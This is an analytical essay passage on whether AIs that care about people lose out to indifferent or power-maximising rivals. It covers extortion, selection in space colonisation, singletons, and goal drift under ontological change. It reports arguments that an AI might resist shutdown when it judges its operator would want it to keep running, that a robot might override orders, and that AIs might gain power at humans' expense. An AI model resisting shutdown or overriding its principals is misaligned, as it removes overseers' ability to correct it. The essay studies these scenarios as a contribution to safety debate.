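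These numbers depend on several assumptions. The weapon has to work even though its owner controls only a hundredth of the world, and the majority must be unable to find and disable it first. The threat also has to be believable, which is difficult because once the caring AIs have refused, the indifferent AI would do better to keep its 1 unit than to destroy it along with everything else. The caring AIs must also be willing to give in. If they could commit themselves to refusing, there would be no point in threatening them. They would also have to consider later extortionists. If they gave in and two more each demanded half of what was left, the caring AIs would end up with an eighth of the world.

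So far, it hasn't mattered that the majority cares about people. Anyone with a small stake and a large bomb could make the same demand of a majority of paperclip maximisers. Caring makes a difference when someone can threaten to do something worse than destroying the world. A paperclip maximiser can't do worse than having no paperclips, but a caring AI would presumably prefer an empty world to one full of torture. If the caring AIs think the threatened suffering is 200 units worse than nothing, refusing is worth

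99(1 − p) − 200p = 99 − 299p.

This is less than 50 once p is above about 16 per cent, so even a threat that is probably a bluff can work.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay on whether groups with different values could trade their way to a good future, gives an example with two people. Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob hands over his resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he will probably think the world would be better if Alice had never existed. The essay adds that people with the right moral views may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of what they own to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat. Laws against extortion might help, but Forethought isn't confident that groups with such different values would agree on them or follow them.

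An adversary could try threatening something that an AI values. This would be hard if the AI were a patient paperclip maximiser, because it could put off making paperclips and have hardly any to threaten. A caring AI can't put off having something to lose, because the people it cares about are already alive.

### Gambling with extinction

An indifferent AI can also take risks with people's lives. Suppose each new industrial process would raise its output by 10 per cent but have a 1 per cent chance of making the air unbreathable. After adopting ten, the AI would have about 2.6 times its original output, and there would be about a 10 per cent chance that everyone was dead. A caring AI would have to look for safer processes or grow more slowly.

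Christiano didn't think recklessness was a big problem, because it seems much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident. Wei Dai replied that some humans do want to kill everyone, for example to end suffering, and that they could build AIs with the same goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage, because they only have to destroy things, while everyone else has to keep them going.

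A paperclip maximiser can be more reckless than a caring AI only about dangers that its machines would survive. If an experiment might destroy the machines as well as the people, it has as much reason to be careful as a caring AI does.

### Time to think and money to spend

A caring AI may also want to reflect before it acts. Carlsmith suggests that less reflective agents could gain an advantage even if they were making mistakes by their own standards. An agent that never asks whether its strategy involves suffering doesn't have to spend time finding out, or give up the strategy if it does.

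The faster industry grows, the further a delay sets the caring AI back. If both AIs' industries double every year, a month's pause would leave the caring AI's industry about 6 per cent smaller than its rival's. If they double every week, it would be about a twentieth of the size. But while it thinks, the caring AI can keep building things like solar panels and postpone only what it can't undo.

Wei Dai suggested that a caring AI that copied a rival might use up something people needed for their own goals before they realised they needed it. He then withdrew the objection, because Christiano expected people to work out their goals before they had used most of the universe's resources. The objection would still apply to anything scarce and irreplaceable on Earth, such as a rainforest.

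Looking after people in the meantime may cost less than we would expect. Suppose a caring AI starts with 100 units, spends 10 on people at the beginning of every year, and doubles whatever is left. Its rival also starts with 100 but invests everything. After n years, the caring AI has

80 × 2ⁿ + 20

units, while its rival has 100 × 2ⁿ. After ten years, that is 81,940 units against 102,400, or about 80 per cent as much, and the ratio hardly changes after that. Spending 10 units every year for ever is therefore like starting with a fifth less. It would be much worse for a poorer AI. One that started with 20 units would never grow at all, and one that started with less would run out. The result also depends on people's needs staying the same instead of growing with the AI's wealth.

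Christiano made a similar point about humans who care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI does. He thought this might give the AI a one-time advantage, but wouldn't otherwise stop people from copying its strategies. Wei Dai called this "too glib", because if people would wish on reflection that they had given more weight to the distant future, even a one-time loss could mean they lose much of the universe's potential value. But for an AI that values present people for their own sake, money spent helping them isn't wasted, since helping them is one of the reasons it wanted influence.

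### Obeying people who make mistakes

Wei Dai objected more broadly that a corrigible AI might respect the many kinds of mistakes people make when they plan. If so, it would do much worse than an AI that understood what people really wanted and used all its abilities to get it for them. Unaligned AIs could make this worse by exploiting the mistakes. He compared the situation to playing chess against a superhuman opponent. You may see that your opponent is getting the better squares, but you can't do much about it unless you let your own AI choose the moves.

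Christiano replied that he had in mind a broader instruction than "start a car company", something more like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it". The AI was meant to satisfy people's "preferences-on-reflection", roughly what they would want if they had thought things through. For instance, a user may not be able to tell whether she is in control of her company, so the AI has to go by what she would conclude if she understood the situation. If on reflection she would want it to gather the same resources as its rivals, it should do so, even if she can't see why they are useful.

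Wei Dai suspected that Christiano was using "preferences" narrowly when he argued that the AI would be safe and broadly when he argued that it could compete. Dai also asked what would happen if someone tried to switch the AI off. If the AI believed that this person would, on reflection, want it to keep running, it might resist, and then it wouldn't be corrigible in the original sense. Christiano answered that being corrigible was different from satisfying people's reflective preferences, and that we might want to insist on corrigibility in every case because the AI could be wrong about those preferences.

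That answer makes the AI safer, but it brings back some of the competitive disadvantage. An AI can compete better when it is freer to act on its own view of what people would want, but their actual orders then matter less.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyzes this trade-off mathematically. In its model, a person knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. One robot always obeys. Another uses her orders as evidence of what she wants and does whatever seems best for her. The paper proves that if the second robot has an accurate model of the person, it does at least as well on average as the obedient one, and equally well only if she never makes mistakes. The worse her orders are, the more the second robot eventually gains by ignoring some of them, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

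Suppose a person choosing between two routes picks the better one 80 per cent of the time. The better route is worth 10 units to her and the other nothing. An obedient robot gets her 8 units on average. A robot that knows exactly what she wants gets her 10, but only by disobeying her one time in five. A robot that doesn't know she gets carsick might pick the better route only 60 per cent of the time and get her 6.

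Milli and colleagues found the same danger in their model of a robot that takes orders from a person. If the robot failed to consider some of the things the person cared about, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than if it had simply followed orders. If it considered extra things that she didn't care about, it obeyed more often and still did better than a robot that always obeyed. The researchers concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

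This disadvantage comes from deference, and an AI can care about people without deferring to them. A paperclip maximiser that obeyed its operators would also make fewer paperclips because of their mistakes. A caring AI that relied on its own judgement would avoid the disadvantage. We might still accept it and want a caring AI to defer to us, as a safeguard in case we made mistakes in building the AI and it doesn't really care.

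### Choosing the rival

In the questions after Carlsmith's talk, someone pointed out that many of these problems could affect a caring AI or an indifferent one. An indifferent AI might also have side constraints, or something fragile to protect. An AI that wanted to preserve one particular coral reef would be at least as easy to blackmail as one that cared about people. An AI that refused to use copper would have a harder time building power lines than one that refused to lie.

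Carlsmith admitted that his argument was slightly unfair, because he could choose whichever rival would give good values the most trouble. Some possible goal would probably give an agent an advantage over a caring one. He took some hope from the fact that whatever process produces real rivals may never produce the most dangerous ones. But he still worried about side constraints and ruthless political strategies, which seemed to him a problem for good values against a wide range of opponents.

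The number of rivals also matters. Suppose that nine in ten indifferent AIs have some handicap as serious as caring about people, and one in ten has none. A caring AI with one rival would have a 10 per cent chance of facing an AI with no handicap. With twenty rivals, the chance of facing at least one would be 88 per cent, and such an AI would be the most likely to outlast the others in a long competition.

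## Would long competition favour agents that want only to grow?

Suppose thousands of AIs compete for many centuries, building successors that mostly share their goals. If some goals help an AI grow faster, those goals will become more common, even if no AI intends this or changes its own goals. Biologists call the same process in living things natural selection. It requires only that the competitors differ and that their successors inherit the differences.

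Such selection should most favour power maximisers, agents that want growth and resources for their own sake. Carlsmith called them "locusts" in his talk, then regretted naming them after a pest. He suggested that an agent may gain a small advantage whenever it starts to value a means as an end in itself, so selection could gradually turn ordinary agents into power maximisers.

### How a small disadvantage compounds

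Imagine that a caring AI grows 1 per cent more slowly than a power maximiser, so that it has doubled in size 99 times when its rival has doubled 100 times. It is then half the rival's size. In general, if an agent's growth is slower by a fraction c, then after its rival has doubled n times the agent will have

2⁻ᶜⁿ

times as much as the rival. When c is 1 per cent, this is half after 100 doublings and less than a thousandth after 1,000.

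A one-time loss of resources affects an AI differently from slower growth. An AI that gave away half its resources on the first day and then grew at full speed would also be half its rival's size after 100 doublings, but it would still be half its rival's size after 1,000. The effect of caring therefore depends on whether it takes resources once or keeps slowing growth. Sparing Earth is a one-time loss that matters less as the AI grows. Checking every new program for sentience and giving every new colony a park both keep slowing growth. The AI can avoid much of this slowdown by waiting to create the parks until it has stopped growing.

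Growth can't compound for ever, because an AI would eventually be using all the power within its reach. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Sun gives out about 2⁴⁴ times as much, which allows 44 doublings. The galaxy's roughly 100 billion stars allow another 37, and the few billion galaxies within reach allow about 32 more. An economy of today's size could therefore double its power supply only about 110 times.

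The table shows how much different reductions in growth would matter after 110 doublings. The last column assumes that one power maximiser started among 999 caring AIs of the same size.

| Caring AIs grow more slowly by | Each one's size compared with the power maximiser | Power maximiser's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 47 per cent | 0.2 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 2 per cent | 4 per cent |
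| 10 per cent | 0.05 per cent | 67 per cent |

A single power maximiser with a 1 per cent advantage would hardly matter, but one with a 10 per cent advantage would end up owning most of the universe. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The table also doesn't account for war. Even after there was no room left to grow, an AI that was slightly better at fighting could keep taking stars from its neighbours.

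### The race to the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modelled how selection would shape space colonists. In his model, colonists land on a world, gather resources and launch "seeds" towards new worlds, though some seeds die on the way. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty world, so it goes to whoever lands first.

Suppose one in 500 seeds survives the journey. A colony that waits until it can launch 1,000 seeds will found two new colonies on average. A colony that launches only 500 will found just one, but sooner. Its descendants won't increase in number, yet they will always reach the next world first. Hanson showed that the same reasoning applies whenever the colonists at the front are multiplying, because they could multiply a little less, travel a little faster and pull ahead. At the very edge, colonists therefore give up all growth in number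 for speed, and an average of only one seed from each colony survives.

Hanson compared competitive space colonisation to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. In his account, colonists who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of building a lasting civilisation. He made a similar argument in *The Great Filter*, where he said that other colonists will come to outnumber those who travel too slowly, linger too long or choose not to copy themselves.

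A slower civilisation might be able to live on what the fastest colonists leave behind. In Hanson's model, the leaders leave a great deal of starlight and matter unused because it can't support fast enough growth. He thought a second wave of colonists with different preferences might use it, and he called this perhaps the most serious thing he had neglected. A wave moving at 79 per cent of the first one's speed would cover about half as much space in the same time, since 0.79³ ≈ 0.49. Colonists that cared about human values could spread much more slowly than the leaders and still get a lot of resources, provided nobody came back to take them.

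Wei Dai objected that the pressure for speed might apply only at the borders between regions, not in their interiors. In a 1998 email, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said someone would have to work out a model to be sure.

Selection also needs many generations, and colonisation may not involve many. *Space races*, a paper on how quickly civilisations could settle the universe, points out that Hanson's colonists travel in short hops, which gives evolution plenty of chances to act. But short hops might not be necessary. *Relativistic Colonization* describes an argument by Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that one solar system contains enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe could then send copies of itself to every star in its galaxy. That is only a few generations, and if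 the probes corrected copying errors, selection would have very little variation to work on. However, *Space races* adds that this plan wasn't designed for speed, so competition within a civilisation might push the civilisation towards a different plan.

### How much is speed worth?

Even without evolution, a power maximiser that set out with faster probes might take most of the universe. If two civilisations started as neighbours and raced for the same stars, the faster one would gradually surround the slower one. If they expanded into separate regions instead, a civilisation that was 1 per cent slower would still reach about 97 per cent as much space, since 0.99³ ≈ 0.97.

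Let d be the distance between their starting points and s the fraction by which one is slower. When s is small, the slower civilisation gets to a star first only inside a sphere with a radius of about

d / 2s.

With d = 10 light-years and s = 1 per cent, the radius is 500 light-years. Our galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across, so the slower civilisation would get a tiny part of it.

This makes Shulman's argument about the Eudaimonians less secure than it first appears, because it depends on how much slower their probes are and how far away the Locusts start. If caring about happiness slowed the probes by only a trillionth, as he guessed, the sphere would be far bigger than the reachable universe and the Eudaimonians would get their full share. But if it slowed them by a millionth and the Locusts had started 10 light-years away, the sphere would have a radius of just 5 million light-years,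 and the Locusts would be first to nearly every galaxy beyond it. The Eudaimonians could be that slow and still get their full share only if the two civilisations had started much further apart.

The speed of light limits how far ahead a power maximiser could get. A probe travelling at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light has about 3.5 times the kinetic energy of one at 99 per cent, but it is less than 1 per cent faster. Once everyone's probes are close to the limit, more fuel adds very little speed. But if the first to arrive takes everything, even a tiny lead may be enough, and a power maximiser would be willing to use the extra fuel to get it.

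### What competition strips away

In the 1960s, the biologist Sol Spiegelman put genetic material from a virus into a test tube with everything it needed to copy itself. He repeatedly moved a sample to a fresh tube and let it copy again. Shorter strands copied faster, so they took over. After 74 rounds, the strands had lost more than four fifths of their length, including the genes for infecting bacteria, which were no use in a test tube.

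Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, thinks the same could happen to people. Much of what we value in ourselves exists because our bodies and minds are limited. As technology removes those limits, people will be tempted to discard whatever the limits made necessary, and anyone who refuses may lose to competitors who have discarded it.

Bostrom described two futures of this kind in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one, minds hand over more and more of their work to specialised modules, until no conscious minds are left. In the other, conscious minds survive but only work, because play, art and friendship no longer help them compete. Either future could come about even if nobody hated art, because minds that spend time on it would leave fewer successors.

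In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) imagined rats on an island with plenty of food and spare time to make art. As their numbers grew, food became scarce. Some rats gave up art to look for more food, and the rest had to do the same or starve. In the end the rats had no art and were no better fed than before.

But competition is rarely so thorough. Kingdoms don't always expand until they collapse, and plenty of companies survive despite wasting money on nice offices. A rat gives up its art only if it is close to starving. There may also be no single type of agent that always wins. Carlsmith gives the example of a shark, which beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, long competition needn't settle on any of them.

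### Selection by customers and armies

Selection could begin long before anyone reached another star. Hendrycks (2023) argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that companies and armed forces are already under pressure to use whichever AIs perform best. He expects the most successful ones to take over human jobs, deceive others and gain power. Species that are selfish towards other species usually have an advantage over altruistic ones, and he thinks this could also be true of AIs.

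*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's argument, uses "selfish" for any trait that expands AIs' influence at humans' expense, whatever the AI's intentions. By this definition, an AI manager that lays off thousands of workers is selfish. So is an AI that helps engineers build a more intelligent successor whose workings are harder to understand, because the successor leaves humans with less control.

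By this definition, even an AI that cares about people could be selfish. If a hospital replaces its doctors with an AI that saves more lives, the AI may be kind, but it has still expanded AIs' influence at the doctors' expense. Hendrycks's argument gives us good reason to expect humans to lose influence, but somewhat less reason to expect that the AIs replacing them won't care about us. Customers may prefer an AI that treats them well, just as breeders have preferred friendly dogs.

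Someone made a similar point after Carlsmith's talk, saying that markets reward whoever satisfies people's preferences. Carlsmith answered that markets satisfy the preferences of whoever has money. If one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples, they can trade efficiently and build excellent factories without doing anything for anyone else.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, explains how people might come to have so little money or influence. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AIs fill these roles instead, that reason disappears, even if no AI rebels. Losing economic power can also reduce people's say in politics, which makes it harder for them to protect the economic power they have left. Carlsmith thinks the clearest statement of this worry is that some values may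 be at a disadvantage even when engineers can give an AI any values they like.

### Races nobody wants

Carlsmith complains that writers on this subject, including Alexander, don't adequately separate two problems. In the first, competition leaves everybody worse off than some alternative. For example, two countries in an arms race would both prefer smaller armies and more money for other things. In the second, competition favours some values over others, and the winners have no reason to regret it.

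Suppose two AIs are racing for 1,000 galaxies, and the winner will get all those that are left. Either can burn galaxies to go slightly faster. If one AI wants happy people and the other wants paperclips, each may burn hundreds of galaxies to stay ahead. Both would be better off if they took 500 each and burned none. They have good reason to agree to this, though they would need some way to trust each other. Carlsmith is hopeful that better technology will make such agreements easier.

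Unlike a paperclip maximiser, a power maximiser isn't saving the galaxies for anything, so it has no reason to regret burning them. Stopping would mean giving up what it values, just as giving up happy people would for an AI that cares about them. It would also welcome an arms race, because it values having weapons.

A power maximiser has the same advantage over a paperclip maximiser. Suppose that burning 100 of the 1,000 galaxies would raise an AI's chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent. A paperclip maximiser can expect 500 galaxies if it doesn't burn them (50 per cent of 1,000) and 495 if it does (55 per cent of 900), so it holds back. A caring AI would hold back for the same reason, while the power maximiser would burn the galaxies for the extra speed.

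In this kind of race, wanting anything besides growth is a disadvantage. A caring AI is no worse off than an AI that wants paperclips, statues or the digits of pi. This fits with Yudkowsky's argument that an AI can pursue power just as skilfully when it wants power only as a means. The power maximiser has an advantage because it accepts plans that would leave the other AIs with less of what they want, not because it plans better.

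### Attack and defence in space

A power maximiser that had used up its own galaxies might try to take everyone else's. Its success would depend on whether attack is easier than defence.

A commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80 per cent likely that space favours the defender in most respects. Sending anything between stars takes a lot of resources, so an AI that reached a star first could use a small part of what it had on defence, and an attacker would have to send far more to beat it. The commenter therefore estimated that letting power maximisers do as they like would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value on average.

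That average could be misleading. If the commenter is right, there is an 80 per cent chance of losing very little and a 20 per cent chance of losing nearly everything. The 80 per cent is also only a guess, and Carlsmith was surprised at how often people told him they were confident about a kind of war that nobody has ever fought. The commenter mentioned one reason to doubt it, which is that the most efficient structures in space might be huge and unable to dodge. An AI that had to defend itself by using smaller ones would give up a lot of efficiency.

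A further danger is vacuum decay, a hypothetical process in which empty space collapses into a more stable state and destroys everything it reaches. If an AI could start this process, it might destroy everything while controlling very little, and guarding each star separately wouldn't help. Another comment on the talk suggested that preventing this would take policing everywhere. A power maximiser wouldn't normally want to start vacuum decay, because nobody gains resources from it, but an agent that wanted an empty universe would.

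If territory were easy to defend, a caring AI could more easily keep what it already had. It could stop growing and spend its resources on things like parks, without having to match its neighbours' growth. Easy defence would help it less in the race for empty stars, because an AI can't defend a star until it gets there. If a power maximiser arrived first, easy defence would help the maximiser keep the star.

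### Limiting the competition

A singleton, an agent with no serious rivals, could stop selection altogether. Hanson (2003) thought that only unified control over the universe would let anyone direct evolution in the long run. Without it, he wrote, the preferences that lasted would be those that produced the most descendants. Hanson (2008) later said that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. Genes work together within a body, and animals within a tribe, but on larger scales they mostly compete.

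Carlsmith says that a singleton, or a large enough alliance, could forbid anyone to create a power maximiser. It could also limit how fast anyone reproduces, settles new worlds, improves technology or builds weapons. He thinks the best futures would need a good deal of this, at least against power maximisers, but he finds it frightening. He compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one would overthrow him.

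People who call for control risk getting a different version from the one they imagine. An authority strong enough to stop power maximisers could become a tyranny, or it could keep out newcomers and prevent improvement, like an old guild. It might also fail, because selection happens among companies, ideas and the programs inside a single AI, as well as among AIs. Carlsmith isn't sure what it would mean to stop all of it.

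Outsiders are another problem for a society that limits competition. Alexander considered authoritarian rule as a way to escape competition, but thought such a society would probably lose to foreign ones without those limits. He hoped instead for what he called a Gardener, a power that would look after human values and could defeat everything else. Asked about aliens, Carlsmith agreed that a civilisation that had held itself back would lose to fully grown power maximisers or get caught in a wasteful arms race with them. But he guessed that life is so rare that there may be nobody else to meet.

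How much control we should accept also depends on how bad it would be to lose to power maximisers. They would need to be intelligent to build spaceships and fight wars, and if any sufficiently intelligent mind is conscious, they would be conscious too. Their world might also be more varied than one full of identical paperclips. Carlsmith takes these possibilities seriously, but still thinks unlimited competition is likely enough to be terrible that we shouldn't simply allow it.

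Limits on competition wouldn't have to stop it completely. Bostrom argued in 2004 that, under certain conditions, the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy to change which traits help an agent multiply. If a power maximiser could grow 10 per cent faster than a caring AI, a levy that slowed it to the caring AI's rate would remove that advantage, and competition could otherwise continue as before. But someone would have to collect the levy from an AI that wanted only to grow, and start while the AI was still small enough to be forced to pay.

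## Which goals survive when a mind rebuilds itself?

Competition can change which goals are common even if every agent keeps the goals it started with. But a superintelligence's own goals might also change if it rewrites its program, discovers that the world isn't as it thought, or builds a successor that misunderstands it. If a caring AI beat every rival and then stopped caring, its victory wouldn't help people.

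### Gandhi and the pill

Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he doesn't want people to die and knows he would kill some after taking it. He doesn't need a separate wish to stay the same. Omohundro and Bostrom expected most advanced AIs to protect their final goals for the same reason, a tendency called goal-content integrity. A paperclip maximiser and an AI that cared about people would each refuse a pill that gave it the other's goals.

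The philosophers Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), they argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails to pursue a goal it has at the time. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it. On the first day she wants a blue wall and works towards one. On the second she does nothing, but by then she no longer wants a blue wall. A critic in the online debate about the paper replied that Marian is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is choosing something that will prevent it.

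They disagree about which goal an agent should use to judge its future. Suppose an AI makes ten things a day for two days and can change its goal overnight. Its goal today is paperclips. The table shows how much each option is worth to it.

| Option | Judged by today's goal | Judged by whatever goal it has each day |
|---|---|---|
| Keep wanting paperclips | 20 | 20 |
| Switch to wanting cakes | 10 | 20 |
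| Switch to wanting sand to exist | 10 | 10, plus every grain of sand on Earth |

An AI that judges future outcomes by its current goal will protect that goal. An AI that judges each outcome by whatever goal it has at the time has no reason to prefer paperclips to cakes, and would do best to start wanting something that already exists. Tom Everitt and colleagues analysed both designs in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016). They called the second kind "hedonistic" and proved that it would modify itself. They also described an "ignorant" agent, which judges outcomes by its current goal but doesn't realise that its actions can change that goal, so it could lose the goal by accident.

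Southan said in the debate that he was only denying that it would be irrational for AIs to abandon their goals, not predicting that they would. His critic expected people to build AIs that judge the future by their present values, because humans roughly do this and nobody has a good plan for making a very useful AI that doesn't. Neither argument favors an AI that cares about human values over an indifferent one, or the reverse. Whether an AI protects its goal depends on whether it judges the future by its present values, and either kind of AI could do so or not.

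### When the world turns out to be different

An agent that wants to keep its goal also has to know what the goal means. The agent describes the world using an ontology, a set of ideas about what exists and how it behaves. If it replaces that ontology with a better one, its goal may refer to things the new one doesn't contain. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. The paper describes an agent that has learned classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When the agent learns quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined, it has to work out what it was trying to do.

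The agent could avoid the problem if its goal were about its own sensors, since those stay the same. For example, it could try to maximize the number it gets from a reward channel. But de Blanc found this unsatisfactory, because the number is only a stand-in for the changes we want the agent to make in the world. The agent might tamper with the channel instead of making those changes.

He looked for a way to translate the old goal. If U(o) is the value of a state o in the old ontology, and φ(o|s) is the probability that a new state s corresponds to o, then the value of s is

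U′(s) = Σ φ(o|s) U(o), adding over all the old states.

To find φ, he looked for translations between the two models, in both directions, that let each model predict as accurately as possible what would happen in the other.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right, can see whether it is at either end, and wants to stand at the right-hand end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. In the best of ten runs, his program matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and split the new middle square about equally between the old second and third squares. The agent therefore still wanted to stand at the right-hand end, as we would expect.

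The goal survived partly because the agent could recognise the end of the corridor. If it had wanted to stand on the third of the four squares instead, the same translation would have given the fourth square of the new corridor a value of 1 and the third about 0.5. The agent would have gone to the fourth, but someone who had wanted it to stay two steps from the left-hand end would say it had gone too far. Nothing else about the corridor would show whether the agent or that person was right.

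De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large ontologies. A superintelligence would presumably have better methods, but they can't find information that the original goal never contained.

### Paperclips and people in the language of physics

Suppose a paperclip maximiser that has always recognised paperclips by sight starts describing everything in terms of particles and fields. It could now define a paperclip as a wire bent into a certain shape, as anything that holds sheets of paper together, or as something people made for that purpose. All three definitions fit every clip in a stationery shop, so it can't use its past experience to choose between them.

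A maximiser would do very different things with a galaxy depending on how it defined a paperclip. A steel paperclip weighs about a gram and contains roughly 10²² atoms. If only the shape matters, and a thousand atoms are enough to make it, the same steel could make 10¹⁹ paperclips. If holding paper matters, the maximiser also needs paper, but it might not need wire. *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a page of questions about the orthogonality thesis, raises the possibility that a maximiser would take liberties with the definition after learning that static electricity can hold papers together. If a paperclip has to be made by people, the maximiser would need to keep some people alive.

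A caring AI would have the same trouble with "person". It couldn't define a person as a particular set of atoms, because our bodies constantly replace their atoms. It might define one as a living human body, or as a pattern of thoughts and memories that could also run on a computer. If the AI could run a mind on a thousandth of the power a body uses, the second definition would let it replace each living person with a thousand simulated ones, which would kill everyone if the first definition were right.

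The caring AI does have one advantage in that it can ask people what they mean. People disagree about whether a copy of someone is the same person, but most could at least say that they would rather not be replaced by a thousand strangers. The paperclip maximiser could ask its builders what counts as a paperclip, but it has no reason to care about their answer unless its goal refers to them.

The AI could also act sensibly without choosing a definition. It could leave living people alone and run simulated minds elsewhere, which would be good under either definition and take few extra resources once it had expanded beyond Earth. It would still have to choose in the early years, when resources were scarce, or if the definitions conflicted directly.

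Most changes of ontology are probably milder than this. Scientists once thought that heat was a fluid and later explained it as the motion of particles, but they kept the concept of temperature because the new theory had to explain the same thermometer readings. Similarly, a steel clip still holds paper whatever its atoms turn out to be. Problems start when an AI looks beyond familiar cases for the arrangement of matter that scores highest under its definition.

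### Does intelligence change what an agent wants?

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky describes the strong form of the thesis as the claim that making an intelligent agent pursue a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. This goes further than claiming that clever paperclip maximisers could exist. He asks us to imagine aliens who credibly offer a million dollars for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them, and a mind that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same thinking. It would also have to settle what counts as a paperclip, but so would we if we wanted the aliens to pay.

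The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what a good enough designer could build. It doesn't imply that a mind trained by trial and error, or shaped by competition, is equally likely to end up with any goal. Much of the disagreement about orthogonality comes from confusing these two claims.

Jessica Taylor, who proved the theorem about coalitions, proposed a middle position in 2024 called the obliqueness thesis. "Oblique" means slanting rather than at right angles. On this view, an agent's beliefs and values can't be neatly separated. Some parts of the agent are both, so they change as it becomes more intelligent, but intelligent agents don't all end up with the same values. Suppose a man who has never worried about fish reads about how their nerves work and gives up fishing. He has learned some facts and also seems to care about something new, and it's hard to separate the two changes.

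If Taylor is right, a caring AI can't fix its values before it starts to think. It may come to care about different things, as people do, and its makers would have to hope that they would have accepted the changes. An indifferent AI's goal would also change, but others would have little reason to mind if it switched from making paperclips to making staples.

The philosopher Nick Land goes much further. In a passage quoted in Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys*, he wrote that "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value." In other words, every final goal in nature began as a means to something else, as when a miser first wants money for what it can buy and then comes to want the money itself. Land thinks that survival, resources, efficiency and creativity are the only real purposes any mind has, and that intelligence matters most because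 it improves all the others. On his view, a sufficiently intelligent AI would want to become more intelligent and would discard any other goals its makers had given it.

Land may be right about where values come from, but their origin doesn't support his conclusion. Parents love their children because ancestors who did so left more descendants, yet most people who learn this don't love their children any less. In humans, traits that began as means to other ends have grown into love, loyalty, music and jokes, as well as curiosity. Pollack accepts that Land's claim about nature is plausible, but replies that if nature has no higher purpose, he is free to choose his own goals, perhaps the happiness of human societies, mastery of himself or loving his neighbour.

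### Five burdens on a paperclip maximiser

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay published online in 2026, turns Land's view into a claim about competition. It accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist and that intelligence doesn't make a mind kind. But it argues that such a narrow goal wouldn't survive learning, self-modification and rivalry, because keeping the goal takes work. The table lists the five burdens the essay describes and whether other AIs would also face them.

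| Burden on the paperclip maximiser | An AI that wants only intelligence | A caring AI |
|---|---|---|
| Learn enough science and strategy to win | Same burden | Same burden |
| Keep the goal's meaning as its concepts change | Must define "intelligence" | Must define "person", "welfare" and much else |
| Go on wanting the goal after learning that its origin was accidental | Same burden | Same burden |
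| Resist changes that would make its motives more adaptable | Lighter | Lighter if its values allow revision |
| Defend itself against rivals that pursue general ability directly | Is one of those rivals | Same burden |

Some of these hardly distinguish one goal from another, since a mind has to learn physics whatever its goal. It is also unclear why learning that a goal arose by accident should weaken it. A paperclip maximiser that learned its goal came from a quirk in its training would consider whether dropping the goal would lead to more paperclips, and usually it would not.

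Keeping the meaning of a goal is a more serious burden, but an AI that wants intelligence bears it too. Intelligence could mean proving more theorems, predicting the weather further ahead or learning new games faster. A mind that devoted a galaxy to one of these would look very different from one that devoted it to another. "More intelligence" may be easier to translate into new physics than "more paperclips", but the essay doesn't show that it is.

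The fourth burden is heavier for an AI produced by training than for an ideal planner. Gandhi easily refuses the pill because he can see what it does. But if an AI is made of many learning parts, its goals might change without it ever deciding to change them.

As with power, though, an AI needn't love intelligence to pursue it. Suppose a redesign takes 10 units of resources and would bring a caring AI 50 units for its people. The caring AI will redesign itself, and so will a rival that loves intelligence. If the redesign would bring only 5 units, the caring AI will decline and the rival will go ahead. The rival will then have wasted 5 units, unless the extra intelligence helps it win the contest. But in that case the redesign was worth more than 5 units to the caring AI too, and it should have gone ahead.

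*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* replies that competition tests whether a mind's motives survive surprises and changes in its concepts, as well as whether it can use intelligence as a means to an end. That seems fair for AIs that are bad at estimating how useful intelligence will be. An AI that loved thinking might make a discovery that a more calculating one had judged too unlikely to pursue. But equal ability should include skill at such estimates, so this advantage would shrink as both AIs improved.

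Intelligence doesn't always win, either. A commenter on the essay noted that ants are very successful because they fit their surroundings so well. Huge numbers of simple programs that replicated quickly and copied each other's methods might outcompete a few very intelligent minds. Another commenter answered that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

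The essay also states what would count against its view:

- more capable models keep their literal training targets perfectly through large changes of ontology;
- self-modifying systems protect arbitrary goals without drifting towards keeping their options open;
- agents that pursue intelligence regularly lose to agents with narrow targets in complex environments;
- reflection doesn't tend to unsettle narrow goals in humans or AIs;
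- a singleton locks in a narrow goal before selection can act.

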